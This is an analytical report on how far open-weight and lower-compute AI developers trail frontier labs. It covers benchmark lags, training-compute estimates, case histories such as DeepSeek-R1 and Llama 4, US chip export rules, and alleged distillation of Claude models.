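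AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the best open-weight model in that field at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These assessments can both be right. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had ever seen, so a model only a few months behind could still be much less capable.

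Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported AISI's result in August. The headline fairly describes the shrinking lag, but AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match April's jumps.

### How long it takes to match today's leader

The time a follower needs to reach the leaders' present level depends on the size of the gap and on how fast the follower improves, so a lag of four months does not mean that the follower will get there in four months.

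Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures from which both times can be calculated. They use METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. The two times are

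time since leaders were at the followers' level = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 = 4.4 months

time until followers reach the leaders' present level = log₂(1.74) × 3.9 = 3.1 months

If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones after about 11 months, but there are good reasons to doubt that the trends will continue. Even Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, says the gap resets with every release cycle, and smooth trends leave out such jumps.

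Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer wait. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A follower improving at that rate would need

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 7 months

to reach the leaders' level. At 10 points a year it would need almost 10 months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So a follower that is four months behind on Epoch AI's measure may well need twice as long to match the current leader. Part of the difference comes from the generous rule for near-ties.

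Nobody can yet say how long followers will take to match Claude Fable 5.2. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long they took in earlier cases. They divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own set of benchmarks, and look for the first open-weight model to match a given leader:

| Leading model | Released | First open-weight match | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
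| OpenAI's o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after a delay of more than a year. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the delay has halved with each period. Three periods are weak evidence for a trend, and the latest delay depends on whether the period starts with Opus 4.5 or with GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks later but scored higher on the study's benchmarks.

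The delay that Cloutier and colleagues found for o1-preview is also about twice as long as Raschka's. Raschka's 130 days run from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to the release of the original R1. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 was still 12 points behind o1-preview, and DeepSeek needed four more months to close that gap.

All three delays in the table are shorter than a year, which supports the claim that followers can match a leader about a year later, at least on benchmarks. But in each case the leaders had released something better by then. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a research advance, and competitors then work out what it did and copy it.

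### What makes lags look shorter or longer

Leaders often finish a model months before they release it, so release dates can make followers look closer than they are. For OpenAI's GPT-4, 218 days passed between the end of training and release. Cloutier and colleagues also consider the case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Anthropic already had Fable 5's level of capability then, Amazon's Ergo was about nine and a half months behind when it came out, not six. The true difference is probably smaller, because followers also need time between training and release.

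Some leading models never become public, or reach only selected customers. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results, and says it may therefore understate the gap.

Followers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build training tasks that closely resemble a public test. On their own benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attributed this preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

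A developer can also choose which results to publicise. In August 2026, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third on another test, which involves developing attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The index is the better guide to overall skill because any one test covers only part of the field.

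The leaders do not always score higher on private tests, though. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of 132 programming tasks, graded by whether the people who maintain the software would accept the model's changes. According to 杨's report, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

Changing the tests in an index can move a follower by several places. On the old Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which both had 53. Four days later, on the new index, Astra had 57, Argon 50 and Kimi 46. A lag calculated by comparing Kimi's score on one version with a leader's score on the other would be meaningless.

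Even a continuous scale can shift as new results come in. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 6 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. By May 2026 the difference was less than 3 points, because Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores. Its two estimates of the average gap, 7 points and 8 points, are therefore not directly comparable. Lags measured in months are less affected, since release dates do not change. AISI avoids part of the problem by giving old and new models the same 70 tasks.

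### Open-weight models as stand-ins for followers with little compute

Nearly all of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is convenient because outsiders can test open-weight models freely. This comparison does not reliably separate developers with little compute from those with a lot. Amazon has far more compute than most followers, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took a larger training run than some leaders had used.

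Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some models, which allows a few direct comparisons. The delay here is the time from the leading model's release to the follower's.

| Follower | Leading model matched | Delay in months | Follower's training compute, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 1.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | About an eighth |
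| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Grok 4 | 7 | About a hundredth |

Llama 3.1 405B caught up almost at once, but it isn't evidence about followers with little compute. DeepSeek-V3 is much better evidence, because it slightly outscored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet six months later with about an eighth of the training compute. The comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates how much compute a follower can save, since xAI seems to have used far more than it needed. Epoch AI also calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. None of the figures includes the compute that the developers spent on research.

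The averages also track whichever open-weight model is best at the time, and the company behind it can change. Several developers are competing to make that model, and only one of them has to do well for the lag to be three or four months. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 32 when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. A developer with little compute should therefore expect to be further behind than the average.

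Choosing Chinese developers as the followers creates a similar problem. They differ from American leaders not only in access to chips, but also in staff, data and how soon they release their models. Raschka finds the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one, although Amazon faces no restrictions on buying advanced chips. Nationality is evidently not a reliable proxy for compute.

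### What a steady lag implies about compute

Epoch AI's average lag has stayed at three to four months while leaders' spending has grown enormously. Followers' compute may have grown about as fast, in which case the steady lag cannot show how they would do with a fixed supply of chips. The earlier delay formula shows how large the gap in compute could then be. At the same yearly rates as before, threefold for methods and fivefold for compute, the leader's advantage after allowing for the follower's special savings is

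R/m = (3 × 5)^(lag in years)

A four-month lag corresponds to a factor of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5. The follower might have two-fifths of the leader's compute and no savings, or a tenth of the compute and a fourfold saving from distillation. Both cases would produce the same lag, but the second follower would lose much more if it could no longer learn from leading models.

The evidence on whether the ratio has been steady is mixed. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's V4 Pro took nearly three times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, released 16 months earlier, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. GPT-5 took about three times as much as GPT-4, released almost two and a half years earlier, which is growth of only 1.6-fold a year. Followers may therefore have gained on OpenAI in the compute used for final training runs, though the estimate for GPT-5 is again speculative.

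Total compute spending, by contrast, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a follower's research compute grew only as fast as DeepSeek's training runs, its disadvantage would grow roughly 1.6-fold a year. By the formula, that would add two or three months to the lag each year. Epoch AI's first estimate is uncertain by about that much, so the measurements could easily have missed such a change.

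### Performance on consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could run on one gaming graphics card were on average 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 7.4 |
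| LM Arena (people's preferences between answers) | 12.4 |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The lag on LM Arena, where users compare answers to their own questions, is consistent with that. But small models were improving faster there, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

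The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for keeping track of the text and 2 GiB for other software, and assumes that the model's parameters have been compressed to about half a byte each. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. Long reasoning takes more memory because there is more text to keep track of. Answers of about 20,000 tokens would raise the 6.6 GiB to 15 GiB and lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

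These results are for running a finished model, not training one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fits on such a card and uses about 6 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to write 100 billion such answers. One of the H800 data-centre chips from the earlier cost example, running at 25% of its peak speed, would take about 900 years to do that training.

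Qwen3-32B took about twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to run on a gaming card. People with one graphics card can use last year's leading capabilities because a company with thousands of chips has trained and published a small model.

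## Case histories of developers that caught up or did not

Individual cases can help explain why one follower catches up and another fails, which an average lag does not. None is a controlled experiment, because developers differ in staff, data and methods as well as compute. Still, a follower that does well with much less compute than the leader, or badly with more, gives some idea of how much the compute mattered. The table compares four models with rivals, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

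| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Rival | Rival's training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | OpenAI's o1 | 4 × 10^25 | Similar on reasoning tests |
| RoseTTAFold | July 2021 | 1.4 × 10^21 | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | Close, but less accurate |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | About 10^26 | Record scores, matched within a month |
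| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Never | 5.2 × 10^25 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Failed |

### DeepSeek-R1 after OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the December version of o1 on 11 measures. R1 was ahead on five and o1 on six, but some of the differences were much larger than others.

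| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 in reasoning, the ability that made o1 new, but not in everything o1 could do. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but scored 17 points lower on factual questions, where the older GPT-4o also beat it with 38.2%. The small student models trained from R1 had a similar weakness.

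The tenfold difference in compute is uncertain, mainly because Epoch AI's figure for o1 is, by its own account, speculative. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. It had to infer GPT-4o's compute from test scores, and when it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. If the estimate for GPT-4o was too high by the same factor, o1 took only about twice as much compute as R1. If it was too low, the gap is larger than tenfold.

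The figure for R1 is firmer. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the R1 paper give the costs in hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and convert them to dollars at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
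|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, a trial version trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

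Many people doubted the V3 figures, but Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated them, and thought it more puzzling that training had cost so much. The figures imply that each chip ran at about 23% of its peak speed, which is low. In V3's mixture-of-experts design, different chips hold different parts of the network, so they have to exchange a lot of data.

The published costs leave out most of the research. V3's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. R1's $294,000 excludes the cost of V3 and earlier tests on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips. Neither figure includes salaries. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, estimates of the full cost of V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The lower end seems more likely based on DeepSeek's own total, at least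 for compute. If final runs took the same share of its research compute as at MiniMax (23%) or Z.ai (12%), the company spent between $26 million and $48 million on research compute.

Adding reasoning to V3 raised the training cost by about 5%, and the two reinforcement learning runs took less than 12 days in total on 512 chips. Those runs therefore account for little of the four months between o1's preview and R1. DeepSeek also had to finish V3 and find a method that worked. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumour is true, a company that already had a strong base model and skilled researchers could copy this advance within weeks.

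DeepSeek's efficiency is easier to judge against Meta's, because both companies disclosed their training time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's V3 matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 2.8 million chip-hours of training, while Llama used 30.8 million on better chips. V3 came out only five months after Llama, so DeepSeek had found or adopted methods that saved a lot of compute. Some of the saving may have come from training on the outputs of other companies' models. Researchers who compare the words that models overuse have suggested that DeepSeek used text from OpenAI's models and later from Google's, though Epoch AI's Anson Ho is unsure how strong this evidence is.

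R1's low price made its technical advantage look larger than it was. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a 27-fold difference. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2

In one case from biology, there is less reason to suspect that the later developer relied on distillation. At the end of 2020, Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a prediction competition. The system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. About seven months later, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which does the same.

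The academic team behind RoseTTAFold knew the outline of DeepMind's approach. AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences using attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, and a single network went directly from the sequences to the finished shape. DeepMind did not publish the exact design, loss functions and training methods until 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so the team had to work out these details itself.

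RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On the competition's proteins, its average TM-score was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape fits the real one, with 100% a perfect fit. The difference would matter to a biologist who needs fine detail, but might not to one who needs only a protein's rough shape.

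The academics got most of AlphaFold 2's result, but the estimate that they used half the compute is shaky. They trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, and its estimate of 1.4 × 10^21 operations implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations a second. The V100 also has special circuits for 16-bit matrix calculations, which can reach about 125 trillion operations a second. If the training ran at 30% of that speed, it took 5.8 × 10^21 operations, almost twice as many as AlphaFold 2.

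Even if RoseTTAFold used half the compute, doubling it might not have closed the gap. In the scaling law for text that Gundlach and colleagues used, halving the avoidable loss takes almost 90 times as much compute. Protein prediction may scale quite differently, and nobody has measured how these two systems would improve with more training. Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute. If so, the rest of DeepMind's method would have helped the academics more than additional chips.

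### xAI's very large training runs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, caught up by building one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations and training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, about 15 times as many. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations. Its estimated training compute was about 12 times that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

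Grok 4 followed in July 2025, about two years after xAI's founding. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million, though the estimate relies on xAI's often vague public statements. DeepSeek's earlier V3 took about 1/88 as many chip-hours. According to TBPN's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), xAI was the first company to spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

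The resulting model, Grok 4, achieved record scores, including 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the next best model got 26.9%. It also scored 100% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, which TBPN took as a sign that test questions had got into the training data. Even allowing for that, a new company had reached the frontier in two years, although competitors such as OpenAI and Google had been developing language models for much longer. This suggests that very large amounts of compute can make up for a late start.

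OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only about a fifth of the compute xAI used to reach similar performance, so xAI could, on these rough estimates, have saved almost $400 million if it had known OpenAI's methods.

GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Grok 4's whole training run cost about 5% of that $9 billion. So although xAI used more compute for its final run, OpenAI had far more to spend on finding better methods, which it could also use in its next models.

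The company, now called SpaceXAI, was no longer among the three leaders in December 2026. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceXAI was renting chips to Anthropic and Google for $26 billion a year, about half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A company that rents this much capacity to its competitors is probably not held back mainly by a shortage of chips, though SpaceXAI may simply value the income.

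### Meta before and after Llama 4

The training runs for Meta's Llama 4 were not especially large, so it is not proof that a rich company can fail despite having plenty of compute. Behemoth, the biggest Llama 4 model, took an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 operations to train, only 1.4 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B and about a ninth as many as Grok-3. Meta said it trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each doing 390 trillion operations a second, or about a fifth of the chip's peak speed at the precision used. At this rate, the run would take only about seven weeks.

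Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training, and never released it. Meta did release the smaller Llama 4 Maverick, but it was a setback for open-weight models after the success of R1, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's V3 took only about 50% more, so the difference between the two models is probably due more to methods and data than to compute.

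In July 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that Meta was going from having few chips per researcher to having extremely many, and expected Meta's training compute to grow as fast as OpenAI's. Meta also hired many researchers from its competitors and rebuilt its training methods from scratch.

The first result was Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new methods match Maverick's capability with less than a tenth of the compute. At the prices used earlier, that would cut the cost of such a training run from about $5 million to less than $500,000. Meta estimated the saving by training a series of small models and extrapolating, so the saving could differ at full size. Some of it must also come from correcting Meta's own earlier mistakes. The comparison excludes the compute for larger models, although some Llama 4 models learned from a bigger one trained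 alongside them.

Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and long agent tasks, where Anthropic and OpenAI were making most of their progress. SemiAnalysis suggested that Muse Spark was a step backwards for Meta relative to its competitors. After nine months of rebuilding and a large increase in compute, Meta had returned to the group behind the leaders.

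Six months later, Meta got closer to the leading models. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models trained at a data centre that can draw about a gigawatt of power. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that the stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. After Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index, its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reported a score of 44 for the standard Muse Wonder. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on that version.

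Meta's researchers also studied what a larger base model adds by comparing Muse Wonder Full with a late version of Muse Spark on tasks that post-training had targeted and tasks that it had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark on the untargeted ones. Meta attributes this to the larger, stronger base models behind the new series. The company chose the tasks itself, and the base models may differ in data and design as well as size. But the finding suggests why a follower with little compute might match a leader on popular benchmarks and still be less useful for other tasks.

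So Meta needed better methods before it could benefit fully from its chips, and more compute then probably helped it improve further. Although Meta could afford almost any amount of compute, it took 14 months from the start of the overhaul to go from a failed model to one near the frontier.

### Moonshot and Amazon in 2026

On the harder index, Meta's Muse Wonder scored two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot, which had far fewer chips than Meta. In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis judged Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The scores are compatible with that judgement, because although Moonshot had caught up with Meta, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

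The previous generation of Kimi is the best indication of how much compute Moonshot uses. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was trained with roughly 5 × 10^24 operations, which is about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute and close to the figure for R1. Moonshot may have used much more for K3, but even ten times as much would be only a tenth of Grok 4's compute, a year after Grok 4 came out.

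Kimi K3 was also more useful in practice than R1. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that account for Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. K3 also had a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5 on four benchmarks that tested long tasks, including software engineering and web research. However, SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable 5, so K3 may not fully match it.

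Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, trailed the leaders by about six months even though Amazon has plenty of chips. Amazon may have trained it with a modest amount of compute, or with a large amount but less efficient methods, so it is unclear whether more compute would have made Ergo a leader.

### What the successes have in common and what selection hides

DeepSeek and the RoseTTAFold team each followed soon after a leader had shown that a result was possible. Both started with considerable expertise, and DeepSeek's V3 model gave it nearly everything else it needed. Neither broadly surpassed the leader. xAI and Meta, which started with weaker methods, used large amounts of compute to get close to the frontier or briefly reach it. No developer in these cases took a broad and lasting lead with little compute.

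Followers that fail are much harder to study because they publish little. For example, Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. To find such models from lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards for scores as high as those of models already known to have used that much compute. This search would miss a poor model trained with the same amount of compute. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's scores, so it could underestimate the compute used to train a failed model.

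The list includes some less successful models because their developers disclosed enough about them. Inflection-2, Aramco's Metabrain and Pangu Ultra each took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet none of their developers is among the main followers of 2026. Inflection-2 came out a year before V3, so older methods explain part of its disadvantage. Still, DeepSeek was unusually good at using its compute, and another company with the same chips might have done much worse.

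Studying only successes also distorts estimates of the delay. Suppose ten developers, each with a tenth of the leader's compute, try to match a new model. Two succeed after six months and the other eight never do. Case histories of the two successes would show a delay of six months, but a developer deciding whether to try should expect only a 20% chance of success.

Large companies find it harder than small ones to hide their failures. Outsiders know about Behemoth because Meta announced it before finishing it, whereas a small company could have abandoned a similar model without anyone noticing. Published cases therefore probably overstate how reliably developers can catch up with little compute, and may make failure with a lot of compute look more common by comparison.

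## What happens when followers lose access to chips or leading models

Most followers so far have had both advanced chips and the leaders' models to learn from, so their successes don't show how much they needed either. Restrictions can help reveal this, because losing chips should lengthen followers' lag if they depend on compute, and losing access to leading models should lengthen it if they depend on distillation. In 2026, the US government tightened access to chips, and American AI companies tightened access to their models.

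The lag should respond differently to each loss. Take a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fourfold saving from distillation. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, as before, it is four months behind. If its compute then stops growing while the leader's continues to grow, the lag increases by

ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 0.59 months every month

If the follower instead loses the compute savings from distillation, its lag rises to ten months and stays there. The rise takes about six months because the follower keeps its existing model, so its lag can grow by at most one month each month.

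| Months after the loss | Lag if compute stops growing | Lag if the distillation saving ends | Lag if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| 24 | 18 | 10 | 24 |

A follower that lost access to both chips and leading models would need 15 months to produce a better model than its current one. The effects of losing only one or the other would be hard to tell apart at first. After six months, the lags they cause would differ by only two months, which is about how much the lags Raschka measured at release varied (from 64 to 130 days). After two years, the difference would be eight months. Real restrictions are rarely complete, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

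### The US rule on remote use of chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. As late as November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres. American law did not stop cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese customers, according to Hess (2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

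The chip controls were a poor test of what happens when followers lose access, because Chinese developers still had advanced chips. Despite the controls, the best Chinese models went from roughly 26 points behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index in September 2023 to about 3 points behind in January 2025, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The gap had widened again to about 9 points by November 2025.

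A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers US export controls (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later gives these companies access.

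Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H800 both peak at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) = 758 chips

It applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones.

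On 758 of these chips, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in about five months, while xAI would have needed 37 years to train Grok 4. The threshold is therefore high enough for a follower that needs as little compute for training as DeepSeek did in 2024 and uses the chips for little else. Newer Chinese models probably need much more compute. If Moonshot used ten times as much compute for Kimi K3 as for K2.5, which is possible but unconfirmed, training K3 on 758 chips would take about six years.

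A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites catch-up rates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, 758 chips could do a year from now what takes between about 2,300 and 45,000 chips today. Barnett concludes that governments trying to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well as compute. A limit on chips would therefore delay followers in reaching a known capability, but not for long if they could still learn the new methods.

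### Reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot expects to release major models every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

If the time between releases depends only on getting enough chip-hours, a doubling of that time implies that about half of Moonshot's usable compute is overseas. The delay formula gives a similar result. Effective compute rises 3.9-fold in six months when compute grows fivefold a year, but the same rise takes 15 months if compute stays flat and methods improve at the same rate.

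If followers released models less often, their average lag would grow even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. If each model is three months behind at release and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With releases 12 months apart, it grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. The average lag would be longer still if the new models were also weaker relative to the leaders.

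Moonshot's forecast is therefore evidence against the strong claim that followers need so little compute that losing chips would hardly matter. It is compatible with the weaker claim that a follower can match today's leader in about a year with much less compute than the leader used. But the forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot might also have reason to emphasise the harm if it wants licences or more chips from Chinese suppliers.

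The chips Moonshot has tried to buy may be better evidence than its predictions. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company planned to make its next major model significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips to do so. A follower that can match last year's leader with relatively little compute may still need much more compute each year, because the leaders keep improving.

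The loss of access may also be incomplete. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents that appear to show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the 256 chips would cost about $16 million a year at the late-November market price of $7.19 per chip-hour. This is too few chips to replace a large overseas supply, but many arrangements of this size would make the rule a weaker test of what happens when followers lose access.

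Chinese chips could replace some of the chips that followers lose access to. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It also says that manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging still limit supply.

Z.ai has already missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A Reuters source said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

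The rule is unlikely to have caused the original delay, since it came into force when the model was already due and gave existing services time to apply for licences. The safeguards are a more plausible cause, as is the difficulty of training such a large model. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the 750-billion-parameter model underlying GLM-5.4. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is accurate, the company kept improving its models while GLM-5.5 was late, and may have responded to the shortage partly by using its compute more efficiently.

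### Alleged distillation of Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In June it made a similar allegation about operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP put the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. The last column of the table compares the alleged exchanges with the 804,745 examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models.

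| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Relative to the R1 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | At least 28.8 million | 36 times |
| MiniMax | At least 13 million | 16 times |
| Moonshot | At least 3.4 million | 4 times |
| DeepSeek | At least 150,000 | A fifth |

These are Anthropic's counts, which nobody outside the company has verified, and they cover different periods. The Alibaba figure covers only 22 April to 5 June and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of useful training examples, because one long programming task can involve hundreds of exchanges and developers discard many answers before training.

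Still, three of the four companies allegedly collected enough data to train a model extensively in areas such as reasoning and coding. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. This suggests that MiniMax valued having the newest model as a teacher, though in the experiments on small student models, a stronger teacher often helped little.

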